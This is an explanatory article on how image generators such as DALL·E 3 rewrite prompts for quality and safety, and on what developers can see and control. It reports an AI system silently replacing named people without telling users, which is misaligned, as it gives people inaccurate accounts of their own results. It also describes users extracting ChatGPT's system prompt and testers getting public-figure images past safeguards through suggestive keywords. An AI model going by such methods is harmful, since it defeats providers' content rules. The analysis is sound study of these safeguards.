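# Developer control over safety-motivated prompt rewriting in image generators

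## How prompt rewriting works and what a developer can control

In many commercial image generators, a language model rewrites the customer's written request, or prompt, and the image model receives only the rewritten version. That version is usually longer than the original and sometimes leaves parts of it out. This step is called prompt rewriting, though companies also call it revision, transformation or enhancement. The best-known example is OpenAI's DALL·E 3, released in 2023.

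Prompt rewriting involves three parties. The provider runs the models and sells access to them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer buys that access and builds a product on it, such as an app that makes greeting cards. The end user types into the app. Rewriting normally happens on the provider's side of the API, so the developer can control only the parts of it that the provider exposes.

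### The path of a request

A typical request passes through six steps:

1. The developer's program sends the prompt to the API, along with settings such as the picture's size. This prompt may already differ from what the end user typed, since an app can wrap those words in a template of its own.
2. A content filter checks the input. The filter is a classifier or a blocklist, and it can only pass the request or block it. It doesn't change a word.
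3. The rewriter, a language model, takes the prompt together with the provider's standing instructions and produces a new prompt.
4. The image model draws from the new prompt.
5. Another content filter checks the finished picture, because an innocent prompt can still lead to a picture that breaks the provider's rules.
6. The API returns a picture or an error, and in some services the rewritten text as well.

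Not every service follows this order. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the help page for the DALL·E 3 models that Microsoft offered on its Azure cloud until March 2026, describes a rewriter that runs before the filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers models from 2026, describes checks at more points. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy before the image system receives it. A monitoring model then examines all the input text and images, and later the output image.

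The order in which the filter and the rewriter run affects what the developer gets back. If a prompt contains a forbidden name and the filter runs first, the request fails and the developer gets an error. If the rewriter runs first, it may delete the name, so the prompt passes the filter and the developer gets a picture of somebody else.

### Why providers rewrite

Prompt rewriting was originally meant to make short prompts resemble the captions an image model was trained on, and had nothing to do with safety. Image models learn from pictures paired with captions, and captions collected from the web are short and often wrong. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind DALL·E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues trained the model on a mixture in which 95% of the captions were machine-written, long and highly descriptive. This made the model follow prompts better, but it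 also meant the model worked best on prompts like those captions, and few people type whole paragraphs. So OpenAI had its language model, GPT-4, expand short prompts into descriptions of 15 to 80 words. In one of the examples in GPT-4's instructions, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a blade that glows blue.

On DrawBench, a set of test prompts, the share of DALL·E 3's pictures that matched the original request rose from 70.4% to 81.0% when GPT-4 expanded the prompts. Two older models gained only three or four points from the same expanded prompts, which fits the idea that the benefit depends on how a model was trained. A model judged the pictures, and Betker and colleagues noticed that it was no better than chance on some tasks, such as counting objects.

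Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *i1*, a Princeton project to build a fully open image model. They trained the same model on different mixtures of short and long captions, then tested each version on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts scored from 0 to 1. They tried the prompts as written, repeated twelve times, and expanded by a language model.

| Training captions | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten |
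|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 60% long | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| All long | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt (middle column) adds no information, yet for the model trained only on long captions it recovers more than half of what rewriting recovers. At least in this experiment, much of the rewriter's contribution came from making the prompt longer.

Prompt rewriting doesn't require a large model or the provider's involvement. Zeng and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a three-sentence instruction. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter that revises prompts before they reach any image model, without modifying that model. A developer could therefore run a rewriter in the app's own code and read all its output, if the image service accepted the result without rewriting it again.

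The details a rewriter adds aren't always useful. In *Prune to Expand*, Wu, Sun and Ma (2026) define prompt rewriting as refining a concise prompt into a detailed description while preserving the user's intent. They argue that the usual training data makes it harder to preserve that intent, because a rewriter trained on dense captions learns to reproduce details with little connection to the request. They therefore cut redundant sentences from the captions before training.

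Providers began using prompt rewriters for safety because the rewriters were already in place and processed every request. A provider can enforce a content rule by adding a line to the rewriter's instructions. Microsoft described a single "safety and quality system message" that enriched the prompt and also discouraged copyrighted characters, public figures, and sexual, hateful or violent content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) likewise attributes several functions to one process: making prompts more effective, removing public figures' names, giving people specific attributes, and describing branded objects generically. The developer receives one rewritten prompt, with nothing to indicate which change served which purpose.

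### Quality, demographic and safety rewrites

These purposes are still worth separating, because a developer might welcome one and object to another. Suppose an end user types the following request, which is invented, as are the rewrites of it below:

> Serena Williams having coffee with a friend, in the style of Takashi Murakami

A quality rewrite adds visual detail. It might produce "Serena Williams and a friend laugh over steaming cups at a small marble table, morning light from a tall window, in the style of Takashi Murakami, with flat bright colours and smiling flowers on the wallpaper." The end user didn't ask for marble or wallpaper, but the rewrite keeps everything they did ask for, including both names. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image models efficiently, forbids its rewriter from changing the objects, attributes, actions or relationships that the user described, and tells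 it to leave an already detailed prompt mostly alone.

The request doesn't state the friend's age, sex or ethnicity, so a demographic rewrite might add them, turning "a friend" into "a South Asian man in his sixties". Providers do this to vary the people in the pictures. OpenAI reported that, without such rewriting, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. The added details don't contradict the prompt, but they can still be wrong for a user who had a particular friend in mind.

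A safety rewrite removes details from the prompt. It might turn this prompt into "A professional tennis player having coffee with a friend, in a colourful pop-art style with smiling flowers." This replaces Serena Williams's name with her occupation and Takashi Murakami's with a list of visual traits. The *Lens* instructions would forbid both changes. An end user who wanted a cheerful café scene loses little, but even a well-drawn picture is useless to one who wanted Serena Williams.

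In practice the three kinds of edit overlap, and one can trigger another. In OpenAI's sword example, the rewrite added detail but also specified that the man was pale. A safety rewrite can lead to a demographic one. Once "Serena Williams" has become "a professional tennis player", the prompt contains a second person of unspecified appearance, whom the rewriter may then describe as a young Korean man. Each edit follows its own rule, but together they change the request more than either would alone. OpenAI warned that automatic rewrites "may alter the meaning of the prompt".

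### Rewriting compared with refusal

Instead of rewriting a prompt, a provider can refuse the request, which returns an error and no picture. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, uses the status "Request Moderated" when its filter blocks the input and "Content Moderated" when it blocks the finished picture. The result is empty in both cases. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes an error with the code `moderation_blocked`, which may include the stage at which the block occurred and a broad category such as harassment or violence.

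If the image generator returns an error, the card app can catch it, ask the end user for a different request, and record how often this happens. After a safety rewrite, the app receives a picture and an ordinary success response, so none of that error-handling code runs. Unless the developer has written code to compare the original and rewritten prompts, the app will deliver the picture of a stranger at a café table as though it showed Serena Williams.

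There is still a fair case for rewriting. Refusing a street scene because the prompt mentions a brand of soft drink would be over-refusal, and showing an unbranded can instead does not harm the picture. Whether a rewrite is appropriate depends on whether the removed item was the point of the request, which the end user knows but the rewriter can only infer.

A developer can learn more from a safety rewrite they can read than from a refusal. The categories in OpenAI's error are deliberately coarse, and the object that contains them is optional. A developer who learns that a prompt failed for "harassment" still has to work out which words caused it. With a readable rewrite, they can compare the two prompts and see what changed, such as a removed name. If the rewrite is hidden, they have only the image to go on.

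Providers can also mix the two methods. Under the rules in OpenAI's 2023 system card, the system refused requests for the style of a living artist, but could either refuse or rewrite requests that named a public figure. It might have refused the invented request because of Murakami's name before considering Serena Williams's.

### Four questions to ask of any system

What a developer can do about all this depends on the answers to four questions:

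1. Can the developer read the final prompt?
2. Can the developer switch rewriting off?
3. Does the response indicate that something was removed, and why?
4. Do content filters still run when rewriting is off?

The final prompt is the text that the image model receives. OpenAI's API returns its rewrites in a field named `revised_prompt`. OpenAI still documents that field for its image generation tool, where a general-purpose language model revises the prompt automatically. A service that has no such field may still rewrite prompts. Microsoft's page is unusual in stating that a deployment that doesn't return the field doesn't have the rewriting feature.

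Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains one simple off switch, the true-or-false setting enhancePrompt in Google's API for its Imagen models. Turning rewriting off may reduce quality. Without rewriting, the score of the model that Zeng and colleagues trained entirely on long captions fell from 0.73 to 0.17. That is probably close to a worst case, since the test prompts were very short. A developer who already sends full descriptions, or who runs a separate rewriter, should see a much smaller drop. Even a real loss of quality may be acceptable to someone who needs exact wording, such as a researcher comparing prompts.

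Developers can't settle the third question by reading the rewritten prompt, because `revised_prompt` holds a new paragraph with no list of changes and no reasons. If a name is missing, a content rule might have removed it, or the language model might have dropped it while rephrasing. A provider could attach an explicit notice to a safety rewrite. Bria, another company that sells image generation through an API, already offers a similar notice. Its optional setting, off by default, returns a warning when a prompt may contain someone else's intellectual property, but it doesn't rewrite the prompt.

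The last question determines how much safety would be lost by turning off the rewriter. If the content rules exist only in the rewriter's instructions, turning it off removes them, so the provider has a good reason not to offer an off switch. That reason is much weaker if separate filters check the prompt and the picture. Several providers let developers control filtering directly. Black Forest Labs has a strictness setting from 0 to 6. Bria has separate switches for moderating the prompt, the input image and the output. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists settings that adjust the filters' sensitivity or disable the generation of people. Google Cloud also publishes a table linking each blocking code to a category and to either the prompt or the picture. These settings show that a provider can offer control over either rewriting or filtering without giving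 up the other, though they don't prove that the filters catch everything a rewriter would have removed.

### Why the end user may know less than the developer

All four questions concern what passes between the provider and the developer. The end user sees only what the developer chooses to display, so a rewrite that is fully visible in the API response can still go unseen by the user.

Developers have ordinary reasons for not showing end users the rewritten prompt. It can clutter the app, as a paragraph about marble tables would in a greeting-card app. It may also reveal the template that the developer wrapped around the end user's words, and it shows anyone trying to get round a content rule which words to avoid. OpenAI gives similar advice about refusals, recommending that most apps keep the main message to the end user generic and use the details for the developer's logs, support work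 and light hints on what to change.

A vague refusal message does limited harm because it still tells the end user that the request failed. A rewritten prompt still produces an image, so there is no failure to report. The developer of the card app can open a log and find that "Serena Williams" became "a professional tennis player", but the end user gets a card with a stranger on it and can't tell whether a content rule removed the name or the image model is bad at drawing faces.

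## What DALL·E 3's rewriting removed, and how well it worked

OpenAI published its system card for DALL·E 3, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, on 3 October 2023. The card is now mostly of historical interest, because the safeguards OpenAI lists for its 2026 image models are refusals and blocks and don't include rewriting. But it shows real prompts beside their rewrites and reports test results. Instructions that users extracted from ChatGPT fill some of its gaps.

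The card describes DALL·E 3 as part of ChatGPT. The user chatted with GPT-4, which wrote the prompts for the image model. GPT-4 could therefore refuse a request or reword it.

### Rewriting among five safeguards

OpenAI filtered the most explicit sexual and violent pictures out of the training data. It then listed five mitigations that work around the image model:

1. **ChatGPT refusals.** ChatGPT declines to write an image prompt for some sensitive requests.
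2. **Prompt input classifiers.** Classifiers such as OpenAI's Moderation API flag messages that may break its usage policy, and the system refuses those prompts.
3. **Blocklists.** OpenAI maintains lists of forbidden text, based on its experience with DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results from early users.
4. **Prompt transformations.** ChatGPT rewrites the request, both to get a better picture and to meet the content rules on public figures, people's attributes and branded objects.
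5. **Image output classifiers.** These examine the finished picture and may block it.

Only prompt transformation changes a request and lets it continue.

OpenAI also described a change that leaves the prompt's text alone. When a classifier flagged an image as "racy", meaning it might contain nudity or sexual content, the system sent the same prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a special flag. The flag made the model generate a new image, steering away from anything likely to trigger the classifier. Comparing the original and rewritten prompts would not reveal this change.

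### What happened to people's names

Before launch, OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small group of users, who made more than 100,000 requests. About 3,500 of the resulting images contained public figures. Sometimes a public figure appeared even though the user had not asked for one by name.

The card prints three prompts in which ChatGPT replaced a name:

| Original request | Replacement for the name | What survives | What disappears |
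|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing a ukulele | "A political leader" | His occupation, the beach, the floral shirt | His identity and nationality |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | "A professional basketball player" | His sport, the race, the painting style | His identity |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | "a well-respected elderly black politician" | His race, age, reputation and costume | His identity and his place in history |

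The LeBron James rewrite probably does the least damage, because a basketball player on a racehorse is still funny. The Kim Jong-un request depends on the viewer recognising him, because otherwise the image just shows a politician on holiday.

The Mandela rewrite keeps the most detail, but a description close enough to satisfy the user may also lead the image model to draw Mandela. OpenAI's caption suggests that something like this happened. It describes the three examples as cases where the early version drew public figures without an explicit request, yet all three original prompts contain a name. Most likely, the model drew recognisable people from the rewritten prompts. OpenAI's outside testers also produced images of public figures by using suggestive keywords instead of names.

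The rewriter could add facts about a person as well as remove them. For *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, Kayser-Bril tested DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024 with the names of German candidates for the European Parliament. A prompt for an image of Alexandra Geese dining with staff became one about "an influential European female politician", although the request did not mention politics. The language model evidently had information about her and used it to write the description that replaced her name.

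### The instructions ChatGPT followed

ChatGPT worked from written instructions, which users could get it to print. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the full text. OpenAI had not confirmed it, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, so the text is unlikely to be made up. The programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025) has a quotation of the artist rule from 7 October 2023 that matches The Decoder's version almost word for word.

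The instructions and the system card agree on the general approach, but they differ on several kinds of request:

| The request contains | System card | ChatGPT's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A public figure | Refuse or rewrite | Suggest other ideas, or silently replace the name |
| A name ChatGPT doesn't recognise | No stated rule | Silently replace the name |
| A living artist's style | Refuse | Replace the name with a description |
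| The style of a dead artist who worked within the last 100 years | No stated rule | Replace the name with a description |
| The style of an artist whose last work is over 100 years old | No stated rule | Keep the name |
| A branded object | Describe it generically | No stated rule |

The instructions treat public figures in two different ways. Under one rule, ChatGPT must not create images of them and must recommend something else. Under a later rule, it must "silently modify" any description that refers to a specific person, revealing nothing about them except gender and physique, even when the user asks it to leave the prompt unchanged. It must also avoid revealing titles, so a president becomes a "politician" and the Pope a "religious figure".

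That second rule also applies to people who aren't celebrities. In the greeting-card app, it would remove a grandmother's name as well as Serena Williams's. Names that appear only as lettering in the picture are exempt, so the cake could still have "Happy birthday, Serena" written on it.

The conflict between the two rules may help explain why ChatGPT behaved inconsistently. The GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* describes a small, undated test with the names of political leaders. When asked for Barack Obama and then for Michelle Obama, ChatGPT drew two white people and gave no warning that it had substituted anyone. For Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Sanna Marin and Janet Yellen, it explained that it would not depict the actual person. Whether it gave a warning also varied from day to day. The GDELT Project points out that a viewer who doesn't know what a leader looks like could mistake the generic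 figure for a real likeness.

A rule that preserves only gender and physique could produce this result for the Obamas, but it doesn't fit the Mandela example, where the rewrite kept his race and age. Either ChatGPT applied the rule loosely or OpenAI made its examples with different instructions.

#### Artists and brands

OpenAI announced on DALL·E 3's launch page that it refuses requests for living artists' styles, and it keeps a blocklist of their names to support this. ChatGPT's instructions are broader and forbid the style of any artist whose last work is less than 100 years old. They give Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples, both of whom had been dead for decades.

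For these artists, ChatGPT is instructed to replace the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement and the artist's main medium. Takashi Murakami might become "playful, glossy, flat, in the manner of Japanese pop art, acrylic on canvas". If the user asks, ChatGPT should say that it can't reference the artist, without mentioning the policy. When a user names a person, by contrast, ChatGPT is supposed to make the change silently.

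Both documents can be accurate. The blocklist may have stopped requests naming living artists before the substitution rule applied, and the rule would then have handled Picasso and any name missing from the list. In that case, a request for Murakami's style would fail visibly, while a request for Picasso's would return an image approximating his style.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted a later version of the instructions for their experiments in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. The adapted version replaces the 100-year rule with a fixed cut-off of 1912 and extends it to studios and other creative professionals. The earlier version named Klimt as safe to reference, but he worked until his death in 1918, so the new cut-off excludes him. The rule on named people still requires the substitution but no longer includes the word "silently". The researchers edited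 the text to emphasise copyright, so some of the differences may be theirs.

Brands are the least documented of the three safety targets. The system card gives no example of a branded object being rewritten as a generic one, and the instructions that The Decoder published contain no rule for branded objects. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not anticipate every case, and warned that the image model associates some common objects so strongly with a brand that it may draw the branded version in a realistic scene. Deleting a brand name from the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee an unbranded picture.

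### What the public-figure tests measured

OpenAI ran two tests of whether DALL·E 3 still produced pictures of public figures. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures, and the system generated pictures from them with its safeguards on. A classifier found the pictures with faces, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the labelled faces. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the pictures from the early version and in none from the launch version.

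The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if all 500 prompts had produced one picture each, a true rate as high as about 0.6% would be compatible with finding none. OpenAI also counted only the pictures that the system generated, so refusals shrink the sample, and a system that refused almost every prompt could also score zero.

The second test was harder. OpenAI took 500 prompts from the early trial that it already knew were likely to produce public figures. These came from real use and were often less explicit than GPT-4's prompts. With the launch version, they ended as follows:

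| Outcome | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused, for example through its output classifier | 29.0% |
| A picture with a public figure | about 0.7% |
| A picture without a public figure | about 36.5% |

The last number is what remains after subtracting the other three. Because most of the prompts never produced a picture, the failure rate is higher when measured only among the pictures produced. Roughly 1.9% of those contained a public figure.

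Neither test isolates the effect of rewriting. For the launch version, OpenAI added refusals, expanded its blocklist, rewrote requests for public figures and introduced an output classifier. Any of these could have contributed to the fall from 2.5% to zero.

The second test shows how the safeguards obscure one another's effects. ChatGPT refused a third of the prompts, so nobody can tell whether a rewrite would have worked on them. The image component then blocked about 44% of the rest. In some of these cases, the rewrite may have failed and the output classifier caught a famous face. Others may have been false alarms or blocks for an unrelated reason. The images that were generated are also ambiguous, because a prompt that only hinted at a celebrity might have produced a stranger without any rewriting.

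To measure the effect of rewriting alone, OpenAI would have had to run the same prompts with and without it, keep everything else fixed, and count the faces before the output classifier removed any.

Outside researchers could later study the rewriting more directly because DALL·E 3's API returned the rewritten text. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned news headlines into 400 prompts, each naming an American politician, and sent them all every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI blocked 17% of the 7,200 requests. Only about 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a political figure's name, and most of those used "Vance" only as a first name. The rewriting typically replaced Tim Walz's name with a description like "a Caucasian male politician".

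The rewriter was very good at deleting names, at least those of prominent American politicians. Greene and colleagues did not measure whether the faces in the pictures resembled the politicians, a failure that OpenAI's early examples seem to show. They did measure how similar in meaning the prompts were before and after rewriting, and the weekly average never fell below 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. A high score does not show that the rewriter kept what the user wanted, since a prompt can lose the one person it was about and still count as nearly the same.

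Their study also shows that it was hard to predict which safeguard a request would meet. When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a lightly reworded version only 25% of the time. Greene and colleagues think automatic rewriting is a likely cause. ChatGPT seems to have relied more on refusal. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates, President Biden and their running mates in the month before the election. OpenAI had noted in the system card that ChatGPT and the API sometimes used different safeguards.

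### Adding descriptions of people

OpenAI published a more informative experiment on demographic rewriting. It tuned ChatGPT's instructions to produce more varied descriptions of people, then tested whether a second language model could improve the prompts further. For the second model, it tried GPT-4 and an older model, GPT-3.5, which it had fine-tuned (trained further) for the task.

| ChatGPT's instructions | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
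|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several subtasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI cautions that they are meaningful only in relation to each other, so 64.0 does not mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of requests correctly. Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, while adding a second rewrite raised it by more than 10, whichever instructions ChatGPT used. The older model did about as well as GPT-4 once OpenAI had trained it for this task.

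OpenAI nevertheless launched with the tuned instructions alone, 13.1 points below the best combination, citing latency, performance and user experience. Changing the instructions added no extra step, while a second rewrite would have delayed each image until another language model finished and given the system another chance to drift from what the user wrote.

These scores concern rewritten prompts, and the pictures were much less varied than the instructions imply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports a test of DALL·E 3 on requests for a single person, such as "a doctor", without describing the person further. OpenAI classified 90% of the people as white and 86% as male. It repeated each prompt 20 times, and for nearly half the prompts every person fell into the same racial category. ChatGPT's instructions may have changed since 2023, so this is not a direct test of the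 launch version, but the results are hard to reconcile with a rewriter that reliably varied each person's descent.

When the rewriter did add descriptions, they could be unwelcome. OpenAI warned that automatic rewriting could alter a prompt's meaning, and recognised that it could also introduce biases and conflict with what the user preferred. One version of the problem, which OpenAI called "over-grounding", was adding specific details to a prompt that didn't need them.

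A single word in a prompt can change parts of the image it doesn't describe. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. As expected, this changed the man's appearance, but it also transformed the blurred scenery behind him. In another OpenAI test, when the prompt described a guitarist as Asian and left the ethnicity of the violinist beside him unspecified, the violinist tended to look Asian too. Describing the guitarist as African had no such effect.

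In one odd example from OpenAI, the scene was a kingdom of tiny potato kings with a palace built of golden potatoes. ChatGPT's instructions were to adjust only descriptions of humans, but it added two humans to a scene that had none: "a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair" and a young white woman with freckles.

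## DALL·E 3's API: a rewrite developers could read but not switch off

OpenAI opened DALL·E 3 to developers on 6 November 2023, about a month after it published the system card. Pictures cost from $0.04 each, according to OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), and the service came with built-in moderation. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 wrote the image prompts during a conversation. Developers using the API sent their own prompts and got pictures back, but GPT-4 still rewrote every prompt. In the launch article, *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, OpenAI told developers that they could not disable this for the time being, and they still couldn't when the model was retired in 2026.

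### The reasons OpenAI and Microsoft gave

OpenAI gave different reasons for the rewriting in different places. In the launch article, it cited only quality, saying that very detailed prompts had produced much better pictures in its research. In its developer guide, it gave two reasons, safety and added detail. Its help page *DALL·E 3 API*, still online in October 2025, mentions only the added detail. A developer who read only the help page would have known that the API lengthened prompts, but would have had no reason to suspect that it also removed names.

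Microsoft sold the same model through Azure and called the rewriting "prompt transformation". Microsoft stated on its help page that customers could not disable or customise it, including its safety guidance on copyrighted characters, public figures and harmful content. An earlier version of the page, *What is prompt transformation?*, lists much the same targets but doesn't mention disabling.

Both versions describe the rewriting as "maintaining intent". In a 2024 post about the same service, *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters*, Microsoft explained that it kept DALL·E from imitating studio characters and contemporary artwork by removing the associated keywords and phrases from the prompt. That is hard to reconcile with maintaining intent, because someone who asks for a cartoon character by name usually wants that character.

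### One request and its response

Microsoft's help page includes a complete example, apart from the filter results and the picture itself. The request has three fields and the response has five:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `prompt` (request) | "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" | The developer's text |
| `n` (request) | 1 | The number of pictures wanted |
| `size` (request) | 1024x1024 | Width and height in pixels |
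| `created` (response) | 1720557218 | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970: the evening of 9 July 2024 in UTC |
| `data` (response) | A list with one entry | One entry for each picture, containing the three fields below |
| `content_filter_results` | Left out of the example | The filters' results for the picture |
| `prompt_filter_results` | Left out of the example | The filters' results for the prompt |
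| `revised_prompt` | An 86-word paragraph | The rewritten text |

The request has no rewriting parameter because the API didn't offer one. The rewriter expanded the six-word prompt to 86 words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, the waters of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. It kept everything the developer asked for, so this is purely a quality rewrite. But a developer who wanted a grey morning, or a few loose brushstrokes, would have got a sunset panorama.

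OpenAI's API reference, *Create image*, defines `revised_prompt` as the prompt used to generate the image, if there was any revision. By that definition, developers could read the final prompt, which was a strength for a service with compulsory rewriting.

### What the field left out

The field held only the new text and did not show what the rewriter had removed or under which rule. Comparing the original and rewritten prompts with a program helped little, because the rewriter usually rephrased the whole request, so almost every word counted as a change.

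Two examples from the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* show why this mattered. A developer making a picture book for a three-year-old found that "excavator" had become "excursion vehicle". Another found that "GTA", the video game series, had become "reminiscent of certain popular modern video games". The first change is almost certainly a mistake, since no plausible content rule would apply to excavators. The second looks like a safety rewrite. The API returned both kinds of change in the same field of a successful response.

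A developer's next step depends on whether a change was a mistake or the result of a content rule. Resending the request may well fix a mistake, but a content rule will probably apply again, and each attempt costs money. With a label as simple as "brand name replaced", developers could have told the two apart.

Developers could also be unable to see the rewrite when a request failed. VK (2024), in *Dalle3 would not generate image for prompt*, described sending Azure a long prompt for a Baroque painting of Athena and Alexander the Great on a battlefield. ChatGPT had already drawn the scene. Azure returned an error suggesting that the *revised* prompt might contain forbidden text, but the message VK posted didn't include that text. A volunteer could only guess that the cause was a famous name or copyrighted material. If the rewriter had added the forbidden text, VK had no way to find it.

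### What developers complained about

Developers began complaining within days of the launch. By 10 November, yk.kazuyuki (2023) was posting test results on OpenAI's developer forum in *Dalle3 API Prompt Modification*. Forum threads like this one are weak evidence of how often rewriting went wrong, since people who got good pictures had little reason to post. They are better evidence of the ways it went wrong, because many posters included both the original and rewritten prompts.

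The thread *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, which drew more than 33,000 views, began with a developer's seven-word request for an acrylic painting of a sunflower with bees. The rewrite added unrequested details, including mottled seeds, pollen on the bees and wispy clouds. The developer thought the picture was beautiful but overloaded, and pointed out that photographers often improve an image by taking things away. They didn't object to safety rewrites where needed.

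The rewrites could change the style a developer had asked for. In the thread *Why the Quality of DALL-E3 API is Significantly Lower*, one developer asked for a strawberry shortcake on a café table in a Japanese anime style. One rewrite instead called for a style similar to "traditional Japanese ukiyo-e from before 1912". Ukiyo-e are woodblock prints, and the best-known ones date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Another developer described the look of twenty-first-century 3D animated films at length and got rewrites that referred to nineteenth-century book illustrations, wood carvings and ukiyo-e.

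The year 1912 is also the cut-off for artists' styles in the version of ChatGPT's instructions that He and colleagues adapted for their experiments. Neither developer had named an artist or a studio, so the rewriter most likely extended a rule about individual modern artists to modern styles in general. If so, the shortcake example was a safety rewrite of a harmless request, and the response didn't identify it as one.

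The API could rewrite the same prompt differently each time it was sent. *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!* reports three runs of the prompt "images of toys". The first rewrite described a children's room with a dollhouse and a toy robot, the second a playroom with a train track around it, and the third a set of toys on a pale surface, including a miniature astronaut. This variety is a serious problem for a picture book, where a character has to look the same on every page, though it might please someone browsing for ideas.

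Developers also couldn't set a seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices so that the same request gives a similar result. OpenAI introduced one for its text models on the day it launched DALL·E 3's API. A seed for the image model alone wouldn't have made results consistent, because the rewriter would still have produced a different prompt each time.

The evidence on other languages is thinner. The shortcake developer tried the prompt in English and Japanese and saw similar trouble in both. An OpenAI employee replied that the rewriter behaved a little differently depending on the language, but not consistently better or worse. Neither of them published figures.

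Some critics liked parts of what the rewriter did. One developer in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* welcomed the extra detail and the greater variety of people in the images, but still wanted to turn the rewriter off for work that needed a consistent style.

### Asking the rewriter to leave a prompt alone

An employee who worked on DALL·E 3 replied in the sunflower thread, explaining that the model was trained to take detailed prompts, promising to tell the team that people wanted more control, and offering two workarounds. Each was a plain-language request to the rewriter, placed before the prompt, not to add anything. One was for very short prompts and the other for prompts that were already long. OpenAI later put the one for short prompts in its developer guide.

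The results were mixed. The sunflower developer tried both sentences. The first worked, but the second produced another paragraph about petals and bees. The employee had expected this because the second was meant only for long prompts. In the shortcake thread, one developer used the documented sentence and got back essentially the exact prompt, but the person who had started the thread still saw substantial style changes. In *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, one developer found that the sentence worked pretty well, with occasional changes, and another found that it did nothing. A developer in *I don't like my prompts being revised* reported that it worked well.

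Nobody in these threads counted successes over many requests, so there is no reliable success rate. Even a fairly satisfied developer in the shortcake thread expected only that at least one picture in 15 would be good. At OpenAI's lowest price, 15 pictures cost 60 cents.

Developers wrote their own instructions against rewriting, including one that threatened to fire the rewriter. Such instructions are less reliable than a true-or-false setting, which ordinary code handles the same way every time. The language model interprets them alongside the provider's standing instructions, so it may comply with one request and add details such as clouds to the next. When it doesn't comply, the API returns no error, and the developer has to check `revised_prompt` after paying for the picture.

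Unlike a setting, which the developer controls, a request can also come from anyone who can write part of the prompt. In the greeting-card app, an end user could type the same sentence into the text box, and the rewriter could not reliably tell whether it came from the developer or the user.

### The case for an off switch

Most of the critics wanted a parameter that made the API use the prompt as written. Several had thought about safety too, and *Dalle-3 is unusable via API* contains a fairly complete set of alternatives:

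- a separate endpoint that checks whether a prompt is acceptable
- a setting that rewrites a prompt only if it is unsafe
- a rewriter that changes only the problematic words
- an error, and no picture, when OpenAI judges a prompt unacceptable
- a way to request the rewritten prompt on its own, without paying for a picture

None of these would have required OpenAI to give up its content rules. Some developers wanted more. One, who started *I don't like my prompts being revised*, thought such precautions should be left entirely to the developer.

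OpenAI's quality argument is a good reason to have rewriting on by default but a weak reason to make it compulsory. The company's tests had shown that DALL·E 3 followed short prompts better after GPT-4 expanded them, and a newcomer who typed six words probably benefited. But a developer who switched rewriting off could judge the pictures and turn it back on if they got worse. Developers could also supply the detail themselves. One contributor to the toys thread ran a fantasy-game website that already used its own language model to turn phrases like "Male Orc Warrior" into full descriptions, and valued having control over that step.

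The safety argument is stronger, since a developer who switches off a safety rewrite may be putting other people at risk. How much protection would be lost depends on what the filters cover. Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* lists the filters that Azure applied to DALL·E 3, and adds that rewriting came on top of them. Set beside the aims of the rewriting, the list overlaps almost completely:

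| Content | An aim of rewriting | A separate filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, hateful, violent or self-harm content | Yes | Yes, on prompts and pictures |
| Public figures | Yes | Yes, on prompts |
| Deceptive pictures of political candidates | Yes | Yes, on prompts |
| Protected art and studio characters | Yes | Yes, on prompts |
| Diversity of the people shown | Yes | No |

Only diversity had no filter enforcing it, and a filter could not easily do so, since a single picture of a white doctor breaks no rule. So, on paper, switching off the rewriter on Azure would have left at least one safeguard against every type of forbidden content.

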